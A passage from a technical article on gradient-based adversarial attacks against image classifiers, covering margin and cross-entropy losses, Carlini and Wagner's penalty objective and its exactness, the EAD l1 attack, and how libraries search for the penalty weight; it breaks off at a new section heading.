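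They then ran a 20-step fixed-budget attack on five defended models, comparing the full margin with raising only the rival class's logit and lowering only the true class's logit. The full margin worked best on the model with standard adversarial training, as expected. On the other four, raising only the rival's logit worked better than using both. Cross-entropy did not solve the problem, since on the imbalanced models it performed almost exactly like lowering only the true class's logit.

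Their remedy, Margin Decomposition, follows one of the margin's two terms for the first part of a run and the full margin afterwards, alternating between the terms from one restart to the next. It lowered the robust accuracy of 6 of 17 defences by over two percentage points more than the best previous single attack. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the true class, as a major cause of the problem. They also caution that the ratio cannot be used to predict how far an evaluation has overestimated a model's robustness, and that the usual checks for masked gradients do not detect the problem.

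These tests did not include a minimum-norm attack. But such an attack follows the same gradient when it uses the margin, so there is no obvious reason it would be immune. DLR also has the margin's two terms in its numerator. Anyone evaluating a defence that uses label smoothing can check for this problem with little extra work by attacking each term separately.

### Treating the loss as something to tune

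Each loss fails in its own way, so some recent work chooses between them by experiment. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) started from the Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues, which needs no penalty weight and always uses the margin. It made the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule interchangeable, with cross-entropy, the margin and DLR as the loss options, which gave 12 configurations. For each model and configuration, an automatic search tried 32 settings of the remaining parameters and kept the one with the smallest median perturbation. The experiments covered 12 robust models in the l∞ norm.

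On each of the nine CIFAR-10 models, the best configuration used DLR, as did 22 of the 27 configurations in the models' top threes. Mura and colleagues attribute this to DLR's insensitivity to scale, which makes the step size easier to tune. But the differences are small. On four of these models, the second-best configuration used another loss, and its median perturbation was less than 1% larger. On two of the three ImageNet models, the margin came first, once by about 5%. Their statement that DLR consistently finds smaller perturbations therefore holds only for their CIFAR-10 results.

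Across the 12 models, the best tuned configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original attack did. The tuning also changed the other parameters, so this improvement is not due to the loss alone.

Mura and colleagues also ran APGD as a baseline on the same 12 models, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, which gives a cleaner comparison of the losses. DLR was stronger on seven models, by as much as 3.5 points, and cross-entropy was stronger on the other five, including all three ImageNet models. This suggests that dropping cross-entropy would be a mistake, despite its problems. Only some models have a saturated softmax, and on the others cross-entropy can be the better loss.

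The attack ensembles that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026 are consistent with this. Their selection procedure adds attacks one at a time, according to how much each improves the combined result per query. The candidates included two minimum-norm versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR. The procedure selected both for l1, l2 and l∞, even at the smallest query budget.

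## Putting size and misclassification into one objective

Once the attacker has chosen a surrogate, a penalty attack minimises a weighted sum of the surrogate and the perturbation's size.

### From the L-BFGS attack to Carlini and Wagner's objective

Szegedy and colleagues built the first attack of this kind. For a target class t, it solves

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

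where the loss is usually the target's cross-entropy. The attack takes its name from its optimiser, L-BFGS, which estimates the objective's curvature from the last few gradients and uses the estimate to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. A box-constrained version of L-BFGS keeps the pixels in range without further help.

Szegedy and colleagues say that they search for the smallest c whose minimiser gets the target label. This is presumably a slip, because c multiplies the perturbation's size. A smaller c penalises size less and makes the target label easier to reach, so the shortest successful perturbation comes from the largest c whose minimiser still gets that label. Carlini and Wagner describe the same search as one for the c that gives the closest adversarial example, which must be what Szegedy and colleagues meant.

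Their own objective puts the weight on the other term:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Moving the weight from the size to the surrogate changes little by itself. Dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change its minimiser, so a weight of 4 on the size is the same as a weight of 1/4 on the surrogate. The only difference is that a larger c now favours misclassification. Replacing cross-entropy with a hinge on the logits matters much more, because the hinge avoids saturation and changes which values of c give the right answer.

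*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) writes the size term as the l_p norm raised to the power p, but leaves l0 and l∞ unchanged. Squaring the l2 norm helps descent leave the original image. With the plain norm, descent stays at that image if c is small. The squared norm has zero slope there, so any positive c lets descent move away, provided the surrogate has a nonzero gradient.

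### The l2 attack at one fixed weight

For a given c, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack runs as follows.

1. Write each pixel of the altered image as x′ᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2, and start from the w that reproduces the original image.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute f(x′) = max(Z_o − Z_t, 0), the hinge for target class t.
3. Compute the objective, ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′).
4. Backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to w, and let Adam take a step.
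5. If the model assigns the target class to x′, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, store it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times and return the stored image.

An entirely black pixel would need a starting w of minus infinity, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the formula's range very slightly. The change of variables also makes dark and bright pixels change more slowly. The slope of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01. Adam partly compensates because it divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient.

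Carlini and Wagner also tried standard gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found solutions as good as Adam's, but Adam was much faster, reaching 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

To reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum, they restart the descent from several random points drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For MNIST's 784 pixels, only about one point in 2,600 would fall within 99% of the radius, so the restarts begin about as far from the original image as the best example, but in random directions.

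A full attack repeats this procedure for several values of c. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions fixing c to save time.

### Keeping the pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner preferred the change of variables because projected and clipped descent each have a drawback. Projected descent interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping moves the image from where the last update put it. With clipped descent, a pixel can drift well past 1, where small changes to it have no effect on f. The gradient of f with respect to that pixel is then zero, even if bringing it back might help. In the formula as they write it, only the size term still pulls such a pixel back.

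Their results support only the second worry. These are the mean distortions for f6, the hinge on the logits, which succeeded every time:

| Target class | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest for each image | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipped descent was 12% to 24% worse than the change of variables. If the reported distances are squared, as they appear to be, the gaps in actual distance are about half as large. Projected descent stayed within about 2% of the change of variables and did slightly better on the harder targets, even though Adam uses momentum. An attacker who finds projected descent more convenient therefore loses little by using it, at least on MNIST.

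### Does some weight make the two problems equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner say, without proof, that the penalised and constrained problems are equivalent, in the sense that for some c > 0 both have the same optimal solution. Optimisation theorists call this property exactness. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) calls a penalty function exact if, for some weight, the two problems have the same optimal value and optimal solutions.

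Let m(δ) be the margin, and let d* be the length of the shortest perturbation with m(δ) ≤ 0. The hinge is zero at that perturbation, so the penalised objective equals d* there. The penalised problem has the right answer if c is large enough that no other perturbation gives a lower value.

Perturbations of length d* or more cannot give a lower value, because the hinge is never negative. That leaves the perturbations shorter than d*, all of which the model still classifies correctly, by the definition of d*. For these, the objective is ‖δ‖ + c·m(δ), and requiring it to be at least d* gives

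c ≥ (d* − ‖δ‖) / m(δ) for every allowed δ shorter than d*.

The threshold is the largest value of the right-hand side, or its least upper bound if no perturbation attains a largest value. Above the threshold, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. At the threshold, other points may also solve the penalised problem. If the size term is the squared norm, both lengths in the numerator are squared.

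In the toy case, the margin at distance r along the best direction is 2 − 5r, or 5(0.4 − r), and no other perturbation of the same length has a smaller margin. With the plain norm, the ratio is (0.4 − r)/(5(0.4 − r)) = 0.2 at every r, so the threshold is 0.2. With the squared norm, the ratio is (0.4 + r)/5, which rises towards 0.16 as r approaches 0.4. Below this threshold, the minimiser stops at r = 2.5c, where the model still gives the right label. From 0.16 up, the minimiser lies on the boundary for every c. (The yes-or-no penalty had the same threshold, but only because the margin happens to start at 2.)

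*Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* (2026) states that, for any weight c, a global minimiser of the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem if it satisfies the constraint. This is because the penalty is zero wherever the constraint is satisfied, so a shorter perturbation that also caused misclassification would have had a lower penalised value. With a hinge penalty, an attacker who could find global minima would therefore need only one value of c for which the minimiser is misclassified.

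### Surrogates for which the equivalence is weaker

The claim does not hold for every function that meets Carlini and Wagner's condition on f. The margin without the hinge meets it, since it is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds (counting ties as successes). With the plain l2 norm, the toy objective along the best direction is then r + c(2 − 5r), and no weight c makes the boundary its unique minimiser. If c is below 0.2, the minimiser is the original input. If c is above 0.2, the objective keeps falling as r grows. If c is exactly 0.2, every r gives the same value.

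Other surrogates give the right answer at a single weight or only in the limit. The table shows the length of the minimiser in the toy case with the squared l2 norm, where the correct length is 0.4:

| c | Hinge | Squared hinge | Target's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.398 | 1.03 |

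With a cross-entropy penalty, the minimiser lies on the decision boundary only when the penalty weight c is 0.32. The penalty keeps falling as confidence in the new label rises, so a larger c moves the minimiser further past the boundary. At c = 1, the perturbation is more than 50% longer than necessary, even if the optimiser finds the exact minimum.

The squared hinge has the opposite fault. Its slope falls smoothly to zero at the boundary, where the size term still pulls inwards, so the minimiser always falls short of the boundary and the model keeps the right label. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, gives the general reason. A penalty that is zero wherever the constraint holds and positive elsewhere has its minimum at the solution. If it is also smooth at that point, its gradient is zero there and cannot balance the gradient of the size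 term. An exact penalty therefore generally needs a corner at the solution, which the hinge has. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* requires only a "large enough" weight, which is right for the hinge but wrong for cross-entropy.

Szegedy and colleagues say that their method would be exact if the loss were convex. With two classes and linear logits this is true, provided that the search finds the right weight, as the 0.32 in the table illustrates. With more classes it can fail. Suppose we add a third class to the toy case and let the target's lead over it be 1 + 4a − 3b. At the closest boundary point, (0.24, 0.32), the target leads the third class by 1, so the minimum distance is still 0.4. The cross-entropy is still convex, but lowering the third class's probability also reduces it, which pulls the minimiser sideways. No weight now gives a successful perturbation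 shorter than about 0.41. The hinge doesn't depend on the third class here, so it still gives 0.4.

### When the threshold is finite

The hinge is exact only if the threshold on c is finite. The threshold becomes infinite if the margin can shrink to zero much faster than the distance to the nearest misclassified point. Theorists rule this out with an error bound, which requires the distance from any correctly classified image to the nearest misclassified one to be at most a fixed constant κ times the margin.

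An error bound limits the threshold directly. From a perturbation δ, the attacker can reach a misclassified image by moving at most κ·m(δ) further. So d* is at most ‖δ‖ + κ·m(δ), and the ratio (d* − ‖δ‖)/m(δ) never exceeds κ. *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves the general version, in which the weight must be at least κ times the fastest rate at which the objective can change. For the plain norm, this rate is 1. For the squared norm, it is enough to consider perturbations no longer than d*, where the rate is at most 2d*. In the toy case κ is 1/5, so the bounds are 0.2 for the plain norm and 0.16 for the squared norm, the same thresholds as before.

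Many image classifiers have such a bound. Dolgopolik (2022) proves in *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions* that every piecewise affine function (one made of finitely many flat pieces) has an error bound on any bounded set, provided that the function is zero or negative somewhere. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks compute their logits from convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and max pooling, which are all piecewise affine. The margin is also piecewise affine, because taking differences and maxima of the logits preserves this property. To include the box, we can apply the theorem to the larger of the margin and the greatest amount by which any pixel leaves its range. So if the box contains a misclassified image, some finite c makes the hinge exact for these networks.

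The set must be bounded. Dolgopolik's counterexample is a function of one variable x that equals 0 for x ≤ 0, then rises to 1 and stays there. As x increases, the distance to the region where the function is zero grows without limit, but the function's value never exceeds 1, so no κ is large enough. This problem can't occur with images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, because the set of such images is bounded.

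For networks with smooth activation functions, *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) shows that, in finitely many dimensions, the exactness of a penalised objective with a lower bound depends only on its behaviour near the globally optimal solutions. Our objective has a lower bound because both of its terms are at least zero. Some finite c is then large enough if the margin has a non-zero slope at every closest boundary point (leaving aside points on the edge of the box). If the margin flattens out at one of these points, there may be no such c. For example, with one feature and the margin (1 − a)³, the boundary is at a = 1, but the margin is so flat near it that no finite c is enough. The minimiser always stops short of the boundary, at about 0.94 for c = 100.

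A finite threshold can still be very large. Suppose that along the shortest route the margin falls from 2 to 0.01 over the first 0.1 units, then falls slowly to zero at 0.4. With the plain norm, c must be at least 0.3/0.01 = 30, while the toy case needs only 0.2 for the same initial margin and distance. This helps explain why Rony and colleagues say that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models.

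The theory doesn't provide a practical way to compute the threshold either. Dolgopolik's proof builds on Hoffman constants, the error-bound constants for systems of linear inequalities. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) uses such constants to bound the distance to a network's farthest linear region, but the bound requires a maximum over all the corresponding polyhedra. An attacker will find it easier to try several values of c.

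### Descent does not always find the global minimum

The equivalence concerns global minima. If descent always found them, the hinge attack would return the same distance for every c above the threshold. On MNIST, however, Carlini and Wagner found that once c exceeded 1, their attack always succeeded but the distances grew. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) likewise warns that too large a weight produces noisier examples. This extra noise does not lower the hinge objective, so it must come from the optimiser.

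According to Carlini and Wagner, a large c makes the first steps greedy, so they lower f as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's size. We can see this in the toy case by running plain gradient descent on the squared norm and the hinge with a step size of 0.1. With c = 0.2, the perturbation grows gradually and first crosses the boundary on the eighth step, at length 0.416. With c = 10, the first step lands at (3, 4), at length 5. From there only the size term has a gradient, so descent moves straight back towards the original input. In the toy case that line passes through the closest boundary point, but on a network with a curved boundary it may cross the boundary much farther from the original input.

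A larger c doesn't remove bad local minima either. In the first section's three-class example, with the squared norm and the hinge, the farther boundary point (−0.5, 0) is a local minimum for every c ≥ 0.25. The objective there is 0.25, compared with 0.16 at the true solution, but a small step in any direction increases it. *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach* distinguishes local from global minimisers. A local minimiser of the penalised problem that satisfies the constraint is guaranteed only to be a local solution of the constrained problem. Random restarts may help the attack find a better one.

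The exact minimiser lies on the boundary, where the scores tie. Descent does not settle there, because the hinge's gradient switches on and off at the boundary. In the run with c = 0.2, the perturbation's length keeps swinging between about 0.33 and 0.41. The attack therefore stores the misclassified image with the shortest perturbation and returns that instead of the last image. The stored image lies slightly beyond the boundary, and smaller steps bring it closer.

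### Size terms that gradient descent handles badly

For l∞, Carlini and Wagner first tried minimizing ‖δ‖∞ + c·f and got very poor results, because the gradient of the l∞ norm acts only on the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm term reduces the first change but doesn't stop the second from growing. After one step the second change is larger, and gradient descent can keep alternating between the two pixels without making progress.

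They fix this by penalising every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺.

The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, presumably by mistake, since negative changes would then go unpenalized. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution whose changes are all below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. Within a round, every perturbation below τ has zero size penalty, so the result is only as precise as the steps in τ. In the toy case, the smallest l∞ perturbation is 0.286. The search succeeds at τ = 0.314 and fails at 0.282, so it may return a perturbation up to 10% too large.

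This was the paper's least impressive attack. For random targets, its mean l∞ distance was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.19 and 0.014 for the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats small signed-gradient steps. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, it did worse than that method, at 0.0092 compared with 0.0078, although the abstract says the paper's attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

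Some software uses the name "Carlini & Wagner" for a different attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another attack library, describes an l∞ attack by that name that uses a change of variables to keep every pixel within a preset ε of the original. Because ε is fixed in advance, the attack's distances are not estimates of the minimum distance needed for misclassification.

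The l0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the l2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel contributed to lowering f by multiplying its change by the gradient of f at that pixel. They then reset the pixel that contributed least to its original value and exclude it from later rounds. When the l2 attack fails, they stop and return the last successful adversarial example.

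The printed rule removes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change. Taken literally, this would remove the most useful pixel, because a pixel that lowers f has a negative product. The intended rule must be to remove the pixel with the smallest contribution in magnitude. In the toy case, the l2 attack changes the features by about 0.24 and 0.32, and the margin's gradient is (−3, −4), so the contributions are 0.72 and 1.28. With the first feature removed, the attack becomes (0, 0.5), which changes only one feature and is optimal. On images, the method stops at a set of pixels from which it can remove nothing more, but a different, smaller set may exist.

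Using the gradient in this rule helps, since removing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave l0 distances 1.5 times as high. For random targets, the attack changed 16 pixels on average on MNIST, where the better version of JSMA changed 45. On ImageNet it always succeeded and changed 410 pixels on average, less than half a percent of the image, while JSMA required too much computation to run.

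### EAD and the l1 norm

The l1 norm has a corner at zero for every pixel, and an l1 attack depends on those corners to leave most pixels unchanged. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an l1 term to Carlini and Wagner's l2 objective:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's attack. A larger β favors a smaller l1 distance over a smaller l2 distance. In the toy case, with c large enough, β = 1 moves the solution from (0.24, 0.32) to (0.16, 0.38). This lowers the l1 norm from 0.56 to 0.54 and raises the l2 norm from 0.40 to 0.41. For β ≥ 3, the solution is (0, 0.5), which has the smallest possible l1 norm.

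Ordinary gradient steps rarely return a pixel to exactly its original value. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, c·f + ‖δ‖₂², and then applies a shrinkage step to every pixel. The shrinkage step restores the pixel's original value if its total change is at most β. Otherwise, it reduces the change by β and clips the result to the valid range. With β = 0.001, a pixel that has moved from 0.3 to 0.3004 goes back to 0.3, and one that has moved from 0.3 to 0.305 goes to 0.304. Chen and colleagues also add momentum to speed up convergence. Matyasko and Chau's later attack, PDPGD, uses the same type of step, called a proximal step, for several norms.

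The shrinkage rule does not quite match the stated objective. In the standard theory, the threshold is the step size times β, but EAD uses β alone, as does the proof of optimality in the paper's supplement. With step size α, the printed rule therefore solves a problem whose l1 weight is β/α. Since the initial step size is 0.01, the l1 weight is at least 100 times the β in the stated objective, and it grows as the step size decays.

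This affects one of the paper's arguments. Chen and colleagues also minimised the same objective with the tanh change of variables and Adam, and they report that changing β has little effect on this version. For random targets on MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered its mean l1 distance only from 22.46 to 22.27, while EAD's fell from 22.63 to 13.56. But the tanh version uses β as written, so it should be compared with an EAD run whose β is 100 times smaller. Much of the reported insensitivity probably comes from this mismatch. For the easiest targets on MNIST, the tanh version with β = 0.01 reached an l1 distance of 12.98, and EAD with β = 0.0001 reached 12.79. On CIFAR-10 the same comparison gives 5.96 for the tanh version and 4.64 for EAD, so EAD does seem to have some real advantage there.

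EAD's results do not depend on that argument. The table gives mean l1 and l2 distances for random targets with β = 0.001. Every attack in it succeeded on every image. The elastic-net rule keeps the successful iterate with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the l1 rule keeps the one with the lowest l1 norm.

| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | EAD, elastic-net rule | EAD, l1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
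| MNIST | l1 22.5, l2 1.97 | l1 17.4, l2 2.00 | l1 14.1, l2 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 13.6, l2 0.39 | l1 8.2, l2 0.50 | l1 6.1, l2 0.61 |
| ImageNet | l1 232, l2 0.71 | l1 69, l2 1.56 | l1 41, l2 1.60 |

On ImageNet, EAD found perturbations with less than a third of the l1 distance of those from Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, but more than twice the l2 distance. Evaluating the model with only the l2 attack would therefore have greatly overestimated its l1 robustness. Changing the rule for which iterate to keep lowered the l1 distance by a further 41% and barely changed the l2 distance, so an attack evaluated by l1 distance should also select its result by l1 distance.

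A larger β does not always produce a smaller perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with the l1 rule, the mean l1 distance fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to excessive shrinking.

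## Finding the penalty weight and what the search costs

A penalty attack works well only if its weight suits the image, and the attacker can't compute the right weight in advance. Attackers usually run the whole attack at several weights and keep the misclassified image from any run that is closest to the original. These repeated runs account for most of the attack's computation.

### Too small and too large

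At the closest boundary point, the size term pulls the perturbation back towards the original image and the surrogate pushes it outwards. With the squared l2 norm, the pull is 2d*, where d* is the distance to that point, and the push is cg, where g is the slope of the margin there. The weight c must therefore be at least 2d*/g. In the toy case this is 2 × 0.4/5 = 0.16, the threshold from the previous section.

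The table shows plain gradient descent on either side of the threshold, starting at the original input with a step size of 0.1. Each entry is the length of the perturbation, and the model gives the wrong label once the length exceeds 0.4.

| Step | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 5.000 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.295 | 2.560 |
| 8 | 0.208 | 0.416 | 1.049 |
| 12 | 0.233 | 0.414 | 0.429 |
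| 13 | 0.236 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| 14 | 0.239 | 0.365 | 5.275 |

With c = 0.1, the perturbation slowly approaches length 0.25, where push and pull cancel, and more steps won't take it any further. The runs with c = 0.2 and c = 10 are from the previous section. With c = 10, the push near the boundary is 62.5 times the pull. After the first overshoot, the perturbation shrinks by a fifth per step until it crosses back over the boundary at step 13, and the surrogate then pushes it out to 5.275. The shortest misclassified perturbation has length 0.43, and later cycles don't improve on it.

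Overshooting can do more harm when the boundary is curved. Suppose the margin is 1 − 0.5a − b − 4a², so the closest boundary point is near (0.41, 0.11), at distance 0.43. With c = 10, the first step goes to (0.5, 1), and the perturbation then shrinks along that line, where the boundary is 0.62 away. The last misclassified point on the line has length 0.72, and a run that stopped after this first cycle would return it. Descent computes a new surrogate gradient only after the perturbation crosses back over the boundary. In this example, the second large step follows a better line, where the boundary is 0.44 away.

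Part of the trouble with a large weight is that plain gradient descent multiplies the step size by c. If the toy run with c = 10 uses a step size of 0.002 instead of 0.1, its first step has length 0.1, the same as with c = 0.2. The perturbation crosses the boundary on the fifth step and shrinks to 0.401 by step 58, which is closer than the run with c = 0.2 ever gets. A large weight can therefore work, but the smaller steps take longer to bring the perturbation back.

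*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) uses this kind of correction in Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack, with an initial learning rate of 0.01/c, and describes a constant initial rate for the surrogate term as critical to success. That reason fits plain gradient descent better than Adam, the optimiser it uses. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step is about as long as the learning rate whatever the value of c. Large weights cause a different problem for Adam. Its running average still contains the surrogate's large gradients after the image has crossed the boundary, so the size term's much smaller gradient brings the image back slowly.

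### The smallest weight that works

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack with the hinge on MNIST at weights from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded at weights below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, where the distance from the original image grew with the weight. They recommend the smallest weight at which the attack succeeds, because descent then reduces both terms together instead of one after the other.

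The perturbation at this weight was within 5% of the one at the best weight for that image 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. These figures compare the rule's choice with other weights and don't measure how far the result is from the true minimum. An attack can close part of the gap to the best weight without extra computation by keeping the smallest successful perturbation found at any weight it tries, including weights above the smallest successful one.

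The rule matters only because descent is imperfect, which is also why the search continues past the first success.

### Bracketing and bisection

Baidu (2019) published a robustness benchmark whose code follows Carlini's reference program and spells out the search:

1. Set the lower bound on c to 0, the upper bound to infinity, and c to a small starting value.
2. Reset the image and the optimiser, and run the attack at this c for a fixed number of steps.
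3. If any step produced a misclassified image, lower the upper bound to c. Otherwise, raise the lower bound to c.
4. If the upper bound is still infinite, multiply c by 10. Otherwise, set c halfway between the bounds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the closest misclassified image from all of them.

In the toy case with a starting weight of 0.01, the search tries 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The third succeeds, so it then tries 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156, 0.184 and 0.170. After nine rounds it has narrowed the threshold to between 0.156 and 0.170.

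Bisection assumes that if one weight succeeds, every larger weight does too. This is true for exact minimisers. Let δ₁ and δ₂ minimise the objective at weights c₁ < c₂, and write S for the size term and f for the surrogate. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

S(δ₁) + c₁f(δ₁) ≤ S(δ₂) + c₁f(δ₂)

S(δ₂) + c₂f(δ₂) ≤ S(δ₁) + c₂f(δ₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (c₂ − c₁)f(δ₂) ≤ (c₂ − c₁)f(δ₁), so f(δ₂) ≤ f(δ₁), which means that raising the weight never raises the surrogate's value at the exact minimizer. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, but in Carlini and Wagner's sweep the attack succeeded at every weight above 1.

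The search needs tenfold increases because plain bisection would waste most of its rounds. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which takes its search from EAD, starts at c = 0.001 with an upper bound of 10¹⁰. Repeatedly halving that interval would take more than 30 rounds to get down to 1, and the search has only nine. Its algorithm therefore bisects only once the upper bound has dropped below 10⁹, so the initial bound effectively means no upper limit. With tenfold increases, nine failed rounds would end at c = 100,000, far below the initial bound.

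*Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) uses nearly the same set-up, with bounds of 0.001 and 10⁹ and nine rounds of 1,000 steps, but its objective measures similarity by mutual information instead of a norm. Grindstaff, Lindberg and Schkoda (2025) still use the method in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, starting at 0.001 and searching up to 10¹⁰. They describe raising c after both failures and successes. Raising it after a success must be a slip, since a search that only raised the weight could not close in on the smallest one that works.

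The search raises c much faster than it lowers it, which is a good reason to start low. After a failure at the start it multiplies c by 10, but after a success it can only halve c, because the lower bound is still 0. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) starts at c = 100 on MNIST and allows seven rounds of 200 steps. Under the usual rule, seven successes in a row would lower c only to 100/64, or about 1.6, where Carlini and Wagner still saw the distances grow. The paper uses these attacks to test a detector, for which a somewhat long perturbation may do no harm, but the same settings would overstate a model's robustness. On CIFAR-10 it starts at c = 1 with nine rounds, which can bring c down to 0.004.

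The number of search steps also depends on the factor by which c grows. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* describes a search that doubles c until the attack succeeds, then moves it halfway towards the lower bound. Raising c from 0.01 to at least 1 takes seven doublings but only two tenfold increases.

### Why one weight does not fit every image

The bound 2d*/g depends on the image's distance from the boundary and on the slope of the margin there. If the toy input had started with a margin of 4 instead of 2, the boundary would be 0.8 away and the threshold would double to 0.32. Multiplying the logits by 10 would cut the original threshold to 0.016. The bound also depends on the target class, since each target has its own boundary and slope.

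On real images, the best weight varies widely. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* plots the best weights that a nine-round search found for MNIST images, and they range from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. An attack that processes many images at once therefore has to keep a separate weight and search range for each image. The best weights also tend to be higher for adversarially trained models, so a weight tuned on an ordinary model may be too small for a defended one. This fits the bound if adversarial training moves the boundary farther away, makes the margin less steep, or both.

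### What the search costs

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of surrogates used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, which takes 200,000 pairs of forward and backward passes for each image and target. In AttackBench, each forward or backward pass is one query, so this comes to 400,000 queries, 200 times the benchmark's limit. Attacking an MNIST digit toward all nine wrong classes takes 1.8 million pairs. Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps, so most of the 10,000 were a precaution.

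The l∞ attack takes even more computation, because each new value of its per-pixel threshold τ requires further runs. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* allows 2,000 steps for every combination of image, weight and threshold, and evaluates only 100 test images because of the computation required.

Early stopping saves some of this computation. Baidu's code checks progress after every tenth of a round and ends the round if the objective has fallen by less than 0.01% since the last check. But each round starts again from the original image and keeps only the bounds on c and the closest successful adversarial example from earlier rounds.

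### Library defaults

Software libraries differ in how much they search for the penalty weight when running the Carlini and Wagner attack, and some don't search at all. Carlini's *l2 attack* defaults to nine rounds of 10,000 steps each, as does the attack library Foolbox. Baidu's benchmark and MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* use five rounds of 1,000 steps, and ARES, a library from THU-ML, allows four rounds of 200. Torchattacks omits the search because it takes too long, and runs 50 steps at a fixed weight of 1.

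| Implementation | Rounds × steps | Starting weight | Learning rate | Most steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 × 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| THU-ML | 4 × 200 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 800 |
| Torchattacks | 1 × 50 | 1 (fixed) | 0.01 | 50 |

The largest budget is 1,800 times the smallest, so readers need the attack's settings as well as its name to judge how strong it was. THU-ML's high learning rate partly makes up for its short rounds, but Baidu's documentation warns that with too few steps, users have to raise the learning rate and get poor results.

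Five rounds allow little bisection. In the toy case, Baidu's default search would stop after trying 0.325, about twice the threshold. For an image that needs a weight of 32, the top of the range found on MNIST, the search would try 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 without success and reach 100 in its last round. It would then return whatever that round found, at about three times the necessary weight, or nothing if 100 also failed. Baidu's documentation is right that the starting weight is unimportant when the number of rounds is large, but its default of five is too few for this to apply.

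Two notes in the Torchattacks and Foolbox documentation could mislead users. The Torchattacks documentation includes a warning that the default weight rarely produces adversarial images and suggests a higher value "like 1". The default is already 1, so the warning presumably dates from a version with a smaller default. According to the Foolbox documentation, the early-stopping option, which is on by default, ends a round once the attack finds an adversarial example. Taken literally, this would skip the steps that shrink the perturbation after the attack crosses the boundary. When measuring distances with Foolbox, it is safer to check what the code does or switch the option off.

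### How much a smaller budget loses

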